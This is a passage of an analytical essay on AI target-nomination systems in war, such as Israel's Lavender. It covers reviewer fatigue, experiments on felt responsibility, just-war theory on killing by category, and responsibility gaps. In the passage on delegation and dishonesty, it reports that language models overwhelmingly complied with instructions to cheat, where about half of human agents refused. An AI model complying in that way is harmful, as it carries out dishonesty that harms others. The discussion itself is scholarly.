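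The effect of volume builds more slowly. Participants in the experiments made ten or twelve decisions, while B., the senior officer who gave the 20-second figure, handled dozens of nominations a day. No experiment has tested a reviewer's attention after a thousand names. RUSI attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large quantities of targets and "old-fashioned analyst fatigue". Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, argues that as AI speeds up targeting, human judgment risks becoming procedural instead of reflective. An army could test these claims with its own records. If fatigue is to blame, reviewers should reject fewer nominations later in a shift, even when the quality of the list stays the same.

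Shereshevsky considers the volume of targets the more serious danger. He and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University point out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find them all. If people find 100 targets a year and software finds 50 a day, the annual total rises to more than 18,000, and that practical limit is gone. Even if every nomination were correct and every reviewer conscientious, civilians near those targets would be in much greater danger. He presents this as theory rather than a finding, and admits that an army in a bitter urban war might have caused as much destruction without the software.

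The remaining explanation is orders, which fits the testimony better than any of the psychological explanations. A reviewer can approve names without trusting the software if orders permit adopting the list, a superior wants more names, and the limit on civilian deaths is fixed. B. did not trust the software blindly, since he could name what he thought was its most common error and considered his own check worthless. The officer who preferred the statistical mechanism to a grieving soldier did trust it, so each explanation may be true of different people in the same unit.

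Orders also make it unclear whose job it was to check. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, AI has not changed the IDF's rule that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. A commander who signs may assume that an analyst has examined the man, while the analyst may assume that the commander has accepted the list's error rate and wants no further questions. Both can then follow the procedure as they understand it without anyone examining the evidence about that man.

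Nobody has tested whether officers would have approved a list of 37,000 names just as quickly if human analysts had compiled it. We would expect the same speed if the quick approvals came from orders, and slower approvals if they came from trust in the software. The Israeli experiment suggests that officers might have approved the human list even faster.

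## Does using an AI weaken the sense of responsibility?

B., the Israeli officer who thought his own check of Lavender's nominations was worthless, may still have felt partly responsible for the deaths that followed, or he may have felt that the responsibility lay with whoever built the list and ordered him to use it. Psychologists have looked for this second reaction, mostly in students, cadets and online volunteers. They have found that people feel somewhat less responsible, but the reductions they have measured are small.

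Feeling responsible is different from being held responsible by other people. A reviewer may feel guilty about a strike that his commander praises, or feel no guilt about one that outrages the public. Some experiments that seem to be about guilt measured how strangers judged somebody else.

### Four separate mechanisms

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person feels less responsible for an act because other people or machines share in it. In the 1960s the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people who overheard what sounded like a stranger having a seizure were less likely to get help if they believed that others could hear it too. A reviewer who thinks that software has already checked a man's file, and that a lawyer and a commander will read it later, has a similar reason to leave the problem to someone else. If diffusion is at work, we would expect him to check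 less carefully when he believes there are more checkers, and the AI matters mainly because it adds another checker.

Moral disengagement is Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off the self-reproach that normally keeps them from harming others. They may describe the harm in mild words, blame whoever gave the order, or avoid finding out what happened. Bandura counted diffusion of responsibility and dehumanisation among these ways, but his theory adds a motive, which is to avoid feeling bad. It therefore predicts that reviewers will rely most on the thought "the system flagged him" when a strike troubles them, for example because they expect it to kill fifteen of the target's neighbours.

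The sense of agency is more basic than guilt. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Someone who presses a lift button that is already lit hardly feels that she has called the lift. A reviewer whose only act is to click "approve" on a finished nomination may likewise hardly feel that he has caused the strike. If so, giving him more of the work would help more than reminding him of his duties.

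Dehumanisation means seeing or treating people as lacking the qualities that make them count as human individuals. It changes how the reviewer sees the victim but may not change how he sees his own role. He could accept full responsibility for approving a name with a score of 83 and feel no distress, because he never pictures the person named. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) distinguishes an animalistic form, which likens people to animals and works through contempt and disgust, from a mechanistic form, which reduces them to objects or data and works through "cold indifference". Fears about AI targeting mainly concern the mechanistic form.

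The officer who said the machine's coldness made things easier could have been describing any of the four. Experiments can distinguish between them better than testimony can.

### Cadets flying a simulated drone

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) describes an experiment similar to the reviewer's situation. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

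The conservative AI also lowered the cadets' sense of responsibility. This fits diffusion better than moral disengagement, because cadets who only wanted an excuse for killing should have had little use for that AI. However, people can also need an excuse for holding fire if it endangers their own side.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, measured the effect in a separate experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. In the difficult trials, an attack would kill enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could lead to the loss of allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for their decision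 on a scale from −100 to 100.

The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would be a fall from about 88 to 85. The difference is statistically significant, but participants still felt strongly responsible when they used the AI. Time pressure had a smaller effect, with ratings falling from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds, and somewhat more in the difficult trials. Salatino and colleagues take this as support for the idea that haste leads people to rely too much on automation. But the comparison pools trials with and without the AI, so haste may make people feel less responsible for whatever they do.

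Participants rated their responsibility slightly lower with the AI, but Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI on how often they attacked. They attacked in about 60 per cent of the difficult trials. This average could hide changes that cancel out, for instance if the advice encouraged some attacks and prevented others. But the experiment does not show that a small drop in felt responsibility makes officers more willing to fire.

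The experiment also did not include a human adviser. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites earlier research in which people felt that they shared responsibility to the same degree whether their adviser was a human or an AI. The cadets may have reacted to having help of any kind. Their lower ratings may even have been fair, since someone who acts on advice has not made the decision entirely alone.

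### The moment of pressing the key

People who rate their own responsibility know what answer is expected of a decent person, so psychologists also use an indirect measure, which *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* explains. People perceive the time between a key press and its effect as shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when an involuntary movement produces the same effect. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding, and they take a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

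*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes an experiment in which a French group used this measure in a flight simulator. When an alarm warned of a conflict with another aircraft, participants chose a new heading, set it and pressed a button to carry it out. The researchers automated this procedure to four degrees. The more of it the machine did, the longer the interval between the button press and its result seemed to participants, a sign that their sense of agency had weakened.

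Online experiments with an artificial partner called Bobby had a different result. Participants had to stop a moving shape, and in some rounds Bobby might also act. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reports that participants said they felt less responsible when Bobby was present, as diffusion predicts, but perceived the interval as shorter, which indicates a stronger sense of agency. Similarly, the drone cadets' stated responsibility fell with either AI, while their implicit sense of agency rose in the morally difficult trials.

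The difference may arise because the simulator took over part of the participants' own work, whereas Bobby and the drone AIs left the choice to the human. If so, an analyst who uses an AI's advice to reach his own conclusion should keep his sense of agency, and one who only confirms a finished nomination should lose some of it. But the method concerns key presses that take effect almost immediately. An officer may approve a name in the afternoon for a strike that someone else carries out at three in the morning, and no experiment with such short intervals can show how that feels.

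Orders can weaken people's sense of agency even when no machine is involved. Medical Xpress (2020) reports an experiment in which people either chose freely whether to give another person a painful shock or obeyed an order. Among civilians, the interval between action and outcome seemed shorter when they had chosen freely, which suggests a stronger sense of agency. If Israeli reviewers had orders to adopt Lavender's list, as the officers said, those orders could have weakened their sense of agency even if human analysts had compiled the list.

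### Getting a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured what people do, rather than what they feel, when they can use a machine. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it.

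| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine, after the participant wrote a rule for every number | about 75% |
| By a machine, after the participant chose its training data | about 50% |
| By a machine, after the participant set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures. The last figure needs some care, because the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have been scored as honest one time in seven. The pattern also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers themselves, so the scoring does not explain it.

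Scientific American linked these results to diffusion of responsibility. That cannot fully explain them, because honesty varied from 75 to 15 per cent across kinds of delegation that each involved one person and one machine. Honesty fell furthest where participants could profit without spelling out the lie, which fits moral disengagement better. But Köbis and colleagues did not measure guilt, so the motive is an inference.

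The finding applies more to commanders and developers than to reviewers, who have the person's name in front of them. An officer can lower a threshold to get more targets without writing down the name of any outsider he is willing to kill, just as the participant can set the dial without writing "report a six when you see a two".

When participants gave their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, but there was no evidence that people asked for more of it from a machine than from a human. About half of the human agents told to cheat as much as possible refused, although they would have earned more by complying, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but an ordinary scoring program cannot refuse. An analyst can object when a superior says to pad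 a target list, but if someone lowers the program's threshold, it produces a longer list.

In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who divided money gave the recipient less when they involved an AI, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI involved it more often. Generous people were more likely than selfish ones to use it, as Bandura's theory would predict, since they had more guilt to avoid. But participants chose whether to involve the AI, so some may have decided to keep the money before involving it. Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found in a game about averting a shared loss.

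### Advice that feels like one's own opinion

Software might also sway a reviewer without making him feel less responsible. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas. A control group answered without outside influence. The others first heard answers that went against common moral norms, either from people on a video call who were working for the researchers or from a synthetic voice that participants took for an AI. The synthetic voice had little influence when it only gave an answer. When it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning, it influenced participants about as much as the human majority did.

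People under pressure from the group often only pretended to agree. More than half of their spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with 2.6 per cent among those who heard the AI's reasons. In interviews afterwards, participants who had heard the AI's reasons described the decisions as still their own. One said, "I was making this decision entirely on my own." Venerina and colleagues present the interviews only as illustrations and did not measure the sense of agency, so nobody knows how common this feeling was.

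If reviewers react the same way, asking them whether they feel in charge will not reveal how much the software has shaped their judgment. A reviewer may sincerely take full responsibility for a conclusion they would not have reached without it.

A field study with American cadets suggests that human advisers can have the same influence. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them to choose between soldiers' deaths and civilians' deaths. The adviser first urged them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, and so did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then urged them to protect civilians, 28 of these 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some of the changes may have been second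 thoughts, but cadets changed their answers about equally often with either adviser.

### Blame from other people

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, conclude that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. They inferred this from how much money other people gave the decision-makers. In their experiment, 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide if another participant received a bonus. For some, the agent was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform exactly as well as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

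After a failure, people gave an average of €1.30 to someone who had delegated to the machine and €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own answers. When the choice was between delegating to a person and relying on one's own answers, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Delegating to the machine therefore seems to have protected the delegator, but the result only just reached statistical significance, and Feier and colleagues did not test whether delegating to a machine had a larger effect than delegating to a person. Participants delegated to the machine and to the person at statistically similar rates, so they do not seem to have expected the machine to protect them.

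Leib and colleagues found no such protection for people who follow advice. Participants could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some had read advice to be selfish, written by a human or by GPT-4. A sample of 633 Americans could then give up their own points to take three times as many from a participant. They took about 16 points from people who had been selfish without any advice and 13 from those who had followed selfish advice, whether from a human or the AI. Yet they considered selfish participants more responsible when they had followed the AI's advice than when they had followed a human's.

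A reviewer who approves a nomination is closer to the second experiment, since he receives a recommendation and makes the choice himself. If he hopes the machine will be blamed instead of him, he may well be disappointed. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* also suggests this, since people in the United States, Japan and Germany who judged a military case blamed a team of a human and a robot about as much as a team of two humans.

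People may find it easier to share blame with a human colleague than with an AI. Leib and colleagues cite a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advisers to algorithms. This may partly explain why the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* approved more strikes on a human analyst's advice, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

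Refusing a strike can also attract blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which a drone pilot had to choose between launching a strike that endangered a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. A reviewer who expects to be judged like that pilot might approve doubtful nominations because he fears blame, rather than because he feels too little responsibility.

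### Do scores make people seem less human?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that the technology reduces people to data points. Lushenko wrote in November 2025 that claims of this kind "have not been empirically tested". In earlier surveys about American drone strikes, he and his colleagues varied the described skin colour, location, sex and gender role of the targets. None of these descriptions raised public support, which was highest among respondents who received no such description. He thinks this suggests that people are less willing to support killing someone they know more about. Another possible explanation is that respondents given no description imagined an obvious terrorist, and the descriptions lowered support by raising doubts about the target's guilt.

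His team has since run a survey in the United States and Israel that varies the words and pictures used for the targets, and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. He expected support to be affected more by pictures that reduce people to objects than by words that liken them to animals, but he had no results to report when he wrote. Even a clear result would only describe the views of the public, which does not review nominations.

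Older research shows that a label can make people crueller. In an experiment published in 1975, Bandura and two colleagues let students set the strength of what they believed were electric shocks for a group of people. The students chose stronger shocks if they had overheard someone describe the group as animals, and also if they thought the shock would be an average of several students' choices. The experiment therefore supports the view that dehumanisation and diffusion of responsibility can both make people crueller. However, a reviewer using an AI system sees a score rather than an insult, and a score might leave him indifferent without making him hostile.

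None of the military experiments described above tested this directly. Researchers would have to give all reviewers the same evidence about the same man. Half would see it with only a score and an identification number, and the rest would see it with his name and photograph. The researchers would then compare how often each half approved him as a target. The evidence must be the same because more detailed intelligence may strengthen the case against a man without making him seem more human.

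Drone crews are the main counterexample to the idea that killing through a screen stops the killer from seeing the victim as a person. They may be thousands of kilometres away, yet they can watch one man for days, see him with his children, and then see what the missile does to him. Some have described lasting distress. Surveys of US Air Force crews have found post-traumatic symptoms in a minority of operators, though long hours and changing shifts add to the strain, so not all of their suffering comes from watching someone die.

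The crews' distress is good evidence that distance alone does not make people indifferent. It is weaker evidence that their sympathy protects anyone, since an operator can suffer over a strike and still carry out the next one. We also can't infer much from it about someone who works through a list. The crews suffer partly because they have seen so much of one person's life, whereas a reviewer like B. might never see the man before the strike or learn what happened to the people around him.

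## Is it wrong in itself to act against someone as a member of a class?

A reviewer's feelings about a strike are not a reliable guide to whether the reviewer acted wrongly. To judge whether treating people as members of a class is wrong in itself, it helps to set aside mistakes about who belongs to the class. Suppose that everyone on an army's list really belongs to the armed group it is fighting, and the army kills them without looking into what any of them has done. Do they have a complaint that a uniformed soldier killed in battle would not have?

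### Killing by system

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, write mainly about autonomous weapons, but they extend their conclusion to killing with AI in general. By systematic killing they mean violence organised around calculation, classification and optimisation. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Systematic killing puts people into fixed categories and suppresses the differences between them, including differences that affect whether killing them is just.
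2. It also divides the work into routine tasks, so the people who do it seldom have to make a moral judgment.
3. People who see only members of a category, and who seldom have to judge, lose much of what would hold them back from killing.
4. AI makes both the classifying and the division of work more thorough.
5. Killing with AI therefore degrades both the targets and the killers, and weakens the restraints on force.

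The support for this is historical. In the Second Boer War, the British organised their drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot and measured success by the weekly "bag". In Vietnam, American commanders counted bodies, and anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes was seen as a potential enemy. An American intelligence source said that analysts in the drone programme stopped using a target's name and thought of him as a "selector". Renic and Schwarz also discuss the badges that classified prisoners in Nazi concentration camps, though they insist that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide.

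Most of these cases are evidence against drawing the class too widely. The British cleared women and children off the land, and farmers in Vietnam died because they dressed like farmers. Accurate classification would have spared them, so these cases cannot show that killing real fighters by category is wrong. They do support the weaker claim that armies killing by category tend to let the category grow. Barack Obama noticed something similar in the drone programme and said its machinery "started becoming too easy". This tendency is a good reason to fear target lists, but it concerns their consequences, and an army could in principle guard against it with strict limits.

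Renic and Schwarz have another argument that does not depend on consequences. They hold that people should be free from systems that cannot weigh their moral worth. A human reviewer can weigh it, even though a scoring program cannot. In a later commentary, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) doubt that the reviewer makes much difference, citing an account of users who approve as many as 80 targets an hour. At that rate, a reviewer has 45 seconds per target and almost no chance to exercise moral judgment. This is an objection to how the army runs its reviews, and it would apply equally if reviewers worked that fast from paper files.

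### War has always sorted people

The commentary was a response to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes. In his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) points out that the law of war itself consists largely of simple classes that soldiers can apply by looking. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he does not intend to fight. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller thinks that frightened people can follow these rules only because they do not have to read minds to do so.

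If acting against people as members of a class were always wrong, every battle between uniformed armies would be wrong for that reason alone, however just the cause. Renic and Schwarz accept that armies have always classified their enemies and that some systematic methods are harmless, so their objection must be to particular kinds of classification.

A scored list differs from a uniform. A soldier puts on his uniform under a rule that both sides know, and he can take it off or surrender, whereas a man with a score does not know which calls or journeys raised it and cannot do anything to lower it. Renic and Schwarz object that someone else chooses the group with which the software compares him. A fighter who hides among civilians has little ground for this objection, since he concealed his status. Civilians who happen to live as he does have better grounds, so the objection matters mainly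 because real lists contain errors.

Heller also replies that fear, anger and fatigue cause atrocities. Machines have none of these, so he argues that if they could follow the law at least as well as soldiers, they should make war less cruel. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite Larry Lewis's finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. But they answer that a lack of passion also removes hesitation, and that some of the worst killing in history was done without passion.

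Both sides have a point, because a machine would not massacre a village to avenge a dead friend, but it would also never refuse an order to destroy the village. Whether its lack of emotion protects anyone therefore depends on the orders. Decision-support systems also leave room for emotion, because people still choose the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths. Heller himself calls Israel's reliance on Lavender and the Gospel a significant cause for concern. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do. He thinks autonomous weapons may meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting.

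The real disagreement is over cases where a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Suppose soldiers would kill 30 civilians in an operation and a machine would kill ten. Someone who rejects the machine to protect the enemy fighters' dignity is accepting 20 more civilian deaths so that the fighters are killed by a person who understands killing. Heller finds this ethically troubling, and it is hard to disagree. He also complains that nothing could falsify his critics' view, but this has less force, because moral principles aren't predictions, and nothing could falsify the view that torture is wrong either.

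Critics have also struggled to say what the disrespect consists of. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that opponents of autonomous weapons have had difficulty explaining why it matters whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. The security writer Paul Scharre, whom The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* quotes and disputes, says that war has no tradition of granting enemies a dignified death. For example, an artillery crew firing at a grid reference does not give the people it kills a dignified death.

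Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* offers a more careful version, in which the principle of distinction expresses respect for the humanity of one's enemies and autonomous weapons fail to show it. But Sparrow admits that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If people kill by means of the robot, convention largely determines what respect demands. People plainly do the killing when they use a decision-support system, so only the argument from convention applies. Conventions can still matter a great deal. Societies differ over how to honour the dead, for example, but nearly all of them treat mutilating a corpse as an insult. But no settled convention currently forbids using a score to help choose a lawful target.

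### What people are and what they do

In the conventional view of the ethics of war, which Michael Walzer defended in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), soldiers on both sides may kill each other whichever side is in the right. They have lost their immunity by becoming fighters. Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) is the best-known attack on this view. His reasoning starts from ordinary self-defence:

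1. A person has a right not to be killed, and becomes liable to attack only through something for which he is responsible.
2. What makes him liable is moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm.
3. A soldier who only defends his country against aggressors poses no threat of unjust harm, although he wears a uniform.
4. Belonging to an army or armed group is therefore not enough to make someone liable.

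A bank guard who shoots at an armed robber does not give the robber a right to shoot him. In McMahan's view, the same is true in war, so soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no right to shoot the soldiers who shoot at them in defense.

If he is right, membership is the wrong thing to list, even if the list is perfectly accurate. The table compares what the two views imply about people in an armed group that is fighting for an unjust cause.

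| Person | Attack people for what they are | Attack people for what they do |
|---|---|---|
| A gunner who fires on towns | Liable | Liable |
| A recruit who joined last week and has done nothing | Liable as a member | Depends on what he has agreed to do and what he knows |
| A cook on the group's payroll | Disputed, because he has no fighting role | Probably not liable, because he contributes little |
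| An outsider who knowingly pays for attacks | Not liable | Possibly liable |

The last row shows that the individualist view is not always more humane. Seth Lazar called the underlying problem the "responsibility dilemma" in a 2010 article. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, many taxpayers and factory workers are liable. If it takes a lot, many conscripts are not liable, and an army could hardly fight even a just war without killing people it has no right to kill.

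McMahan does not want armies to apply his theory directly. He thinks the law should keep treating soldiers on both sides alike and protecting civilians, because nobody in a war can judge each person's responsibility and each side believes it is in the right. An army that ignored this advice could build a system to score civilians for their contributions to the enemy's cause. That system would probably do more harm than one that looked only for members.

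The conventional view therefore suits users of a scored list better, since the score is meant to estimate membership. But neither view makes the target's neighbours liable. The family in the flat above may die as a side effect of a lawful strike, and any justification for their deaths must rest on something other than the target's membership.

### Two suspects with the same probability

Real lists contain errors, so now suppose only that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 90 of every 100 people with a score of 90 belong to the class. The reviewer then knows that each person with that score is 90 per cent likely to be a member. A long debate about evidence in court bears on whether that is enough to justify acting against someone.

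Ilya and Jonas are invented suspects in separate burglaries, and each is 90 per cent likely to be guilty. Ilya was one of a hundred men who entered a warehouse one night. A camera shows 90 of them leaving with stolen goods, but it was too dark to make out any faces. Jonas was one of ten people with keys to a building that a single thief burgled. Without further evidence, each of the ten was equally likely to be the thief. A neighbour who knows them all says she saw Jonas, and witnesses in such conditions name the right person nine times out of ten.

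Many people would convict Jonas, or at least consider it, but not Ilya. Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to explain why in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). Applied to Ilya, her argument goes like this:

1. To hold someone liable for an act, a court needs more than a high probability that he did it. It needs a reason to think that its verdict would not be true merely by luck.
2. Evidence supplies such a reason only if it has an appropriate causal connection with the act.
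3. The proportion of thieves in the warehouse has no such connection with anything Ilya did.
4. A court should therefore not hold Ilya liable on that proportion alone, although he is as likely to be guilty as Jonas.

If Jonas is the thief, the neighbour named him because she saw him. If he is innocent, the chance that she would name him was only one in 90. Her testimony raised the probability of his guilt from 10 to 90 per cent. The evidence against Ilya would be the same whether he stole anything or stood by the door and watched.

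Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), defends the reply that all evidence relies on generalisation. The court trusts the neighbour because witnesses like her are usually right, which is a statistic about a class of witnesses. If courts convicted everyone in the warehouse, they would punish ten innocent people, about as many as if they convicted the suspects in a hundred cases like Jonas's.

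Schauer is right that no evidence is free of generalisation, and the count of innocent people is a problem for Thomson. But Jonas can contest a mistake by questioning the neighbour's eyesight or showing that the thief was taller, while Ilya can only say that he was one of the ten, which all hundred men would say. The incentives also differ, because if being in the warehouse is enough for a conviction, a man who is already inside gains nothing by not stealing.

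A target score can resemble the evidence against either man. In the earlier example of an army searching a million people, a flag at the strict threshold raised the probability of membership from 3 to 71 per cent. Like the neighbour's testimony, the flag would probably have been absent if the man flagged were not a member. Thomson's test would still distinguish between traits, because membership may cause a courier to drive at night but does not usually cause him to have grown up in a street where many members live. A score based largely on where he grew up therefore puts him in Ilya's position.

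The system flags only 1 per cent of outsiders overall, but it might flag nearly every outsider who, like the baker, delivers bread before dawn and keeps buying cheap SIM cards. For him, the flag would then be no more informative than the camera was for Ilya. Jonas would have the same problem if he had a twin, which again shows that all evidence relies on generalisation. In both cases, somebody has to look for the fact that undermines the inference, and a reviewer who sees only a score doesn't know what to look for.

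Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) explains why looking for that fact is a matter of respect as well as accuracy. In his account, treating someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to available evidence of how he has used his freedom to shape his own life, and not judging his choices as if he were incapable of choosing differently. It does not require avoiding statistics. A reviewer who knows about the bakery and ignores it violates the first requirement. The official in Xinjiang who listed someone as untrustworthy partly for being born after the 1980s violated both.

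The duty covers only evidence that is reasonably available. A reviewer with 20 seconds per name can truthfully say that he had no time to find the bakery, but the army cannot use that time limit to excuse its ignorance if it set the limit unnecessarily.

Eidelson's duty also covers only evidence relevant to the decision. If soldiers may be attacked simply for being soldiers, a conscript's choices are irrelevant, and an army does not disrespect him by ignoring them. It must still take care to establish whether he is a soldier. If people are liable to attack only for what they do, his choices are the main thing the army needs to know. How closely a reviewer must look at a person therefore depends on which view of liability is correct.

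Thomson was writing about courts, and an attack is not a punishment. A guard who is only fairly sure that a car speeding towards a checkpoint carries a bomb may shoot at the driver without proof that would satisfy a jury, because the danger is immediate and the guard has no time to learn more. A man asleep at home whose name has been on a list for a month poses no immediate danger, and there is time to learn more about him. The police analogy is closer to his case, and a high score is a better reason to investigate him than to kill him.

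### Lawful targets that armies used to leave alone

The lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky make an argument about restraint that would hold even if every target were lawful and every reviewer careful. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they object to autonomous weapons even on the assumption that the weapons follow the rules of combat better than humans do. In an essay on choosing not to use force, they explain that they make this assumption because critics who rely on machines' inaccuracy cannot rule out that the machines will improve. Their argument about decision-support systems starts from a similar assumption. The law permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and armies have spared many such targets for moral or practical reasons as well as for lack of capacity. Software that nominates targets in bulk removes much of the limit on capacity, so armies can become far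 more destructive without breaking the law.

The law doesn't account for the total harm of many attacks because it assesses each attack separately. Suppose every strike in a war kills two civilians, which is proportionate to its military advantage. An army that finds and attacks 100 targets a year kills 200 civilians. If software finds 50 targets a day and the army attacks them all, it kills 36,500 civilians a year. Each strike is as lawful as before, and nobody has had to judge whether the total was justified.

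Heller doubts that sparing lawful targets is humane. He argues that a decision not to kill can have unintended consequences that make a war crueller, and that biases and hostile feelings accompany compassion. A fighter whom an officer spares today may kill civilians next week, and an officer who spares men who remind him of his brother may be harsher to everyone else. This is a fair warning about individual acts of mercy, but it is less persuasive when an army spares targets because its capacity is limited. An army that can attack only 100 targets has a reason to choose the important ones, so the targets it spares are mostly those whose destruction would have helped it least.

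That suggests a simple answer to Shany and Shereshevsky. If the extra targets are unimportant, the existing rule should already forbid killing many civilians to reach them. Shereshevsky thinks the rule doesn't work that way because it leaves commanders too much discretion. He describes two possible changes. The law could presume that a strike prepared with a decision-support system is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Both changes are part of a longer argument in the two lawyers' article "Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War" (International Law Studies, *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law*, 2026).

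The fixed number does not fit the argument very well. A ceiling of two deaths per strike would prevent none of the 36,500 deaths in the example, because it does not limit the number of strikes. Officers might also come to treat the ceiling as an allowance, as they reportedly did in Gaza. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would reduce the total, but somebody has to define "high-value", and an army short of targets can stretch the definition to include a sergeant. Shereshevsky acknowledges the problem of definition. He also warns that the defenders may respond by moving their fighters and equipment deeper among civilians, which would endanger the people the rule was meant to protect.

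A rule for AI-assisted strikes alone could also be evaded, because an analyst could copy a name from the software into an ordinary file and present it as his own nomination. Civilians near the target are in the same danger wherever the name came from, so it would be simpler to apply the stricter test to every strike.

Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would have struck as widely without the software, within the limits of what people can do. The history Renic and Schwarz tell gives some reason to think they might have. Estimates of violent deaths in Vietnam range from 1.1 million to 3.8 million. The CIA's Phoenix Program, in which the American military took part, compiled lists of named people suspected of working for the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, but accounted for only a small share of those deaths. An army that cannot tell who its enemies are may hold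 back, or it may treat the whole population as the enemy. The restraint argument is therefore most convincing for an army that insists on a specific lawful target before each strike, because a shortage of targets then limits how much it can destroy.

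## Who is responsible, and how can responsibility be fixed in advance?

When an army sorts people by score, each killing results from many decisions. The baker who drives at night and keeps buying cheap SIM cards, for instance, scores between the two thresholds in the earlier example, so he is not on the strict list. The colonel who runs the system then lowers the threshold because the air force is short of targets, and a week later a bomb kills the baker at home with his wife and three children. No one disobeyed an order or meant to kill a baker.

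| Person | What they decided | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who chose the training examples | Counted the group's supply drivers as members | Some of the drivers never fought | Labelled drivers separately, which might have lowered the baker's score |
| Colonel who set the threshold | Moved from the strict threshold to the looser one | Only about 13 per cent of the added names were likely to be members | Kept the strict threshold, or used the added names only as leads |
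| General who set the permitted harm | Allowed five civilian deaths per ordinary member | The list contained errors, but not how many | Forbidden strikes on ordinary members at home |
| Reviewer | Approved the name in 40 seconds | The score, the phone's movements and his own daily quota | Looked up the address and found the bakery, or refused to sign |
| Commander who gave the order | Approved the strike | A reviewer had passed the name, and four civilians were probably at home | Asked what the reviewer had checked |

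The general could have saved the family, though the air force might still have hit the baker on the road. Any of the others might have saved all five people. But the analyst expected the reviewers to tell drivers from gunners, the reviewer assumed the colonel's staff had tested the list, and the commander thought the reviewer had read a file.

### Is nobody responsible?

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control its behaviour. It would then be unfair to blame them for harm the machine causes, and there is nobody else to blame.

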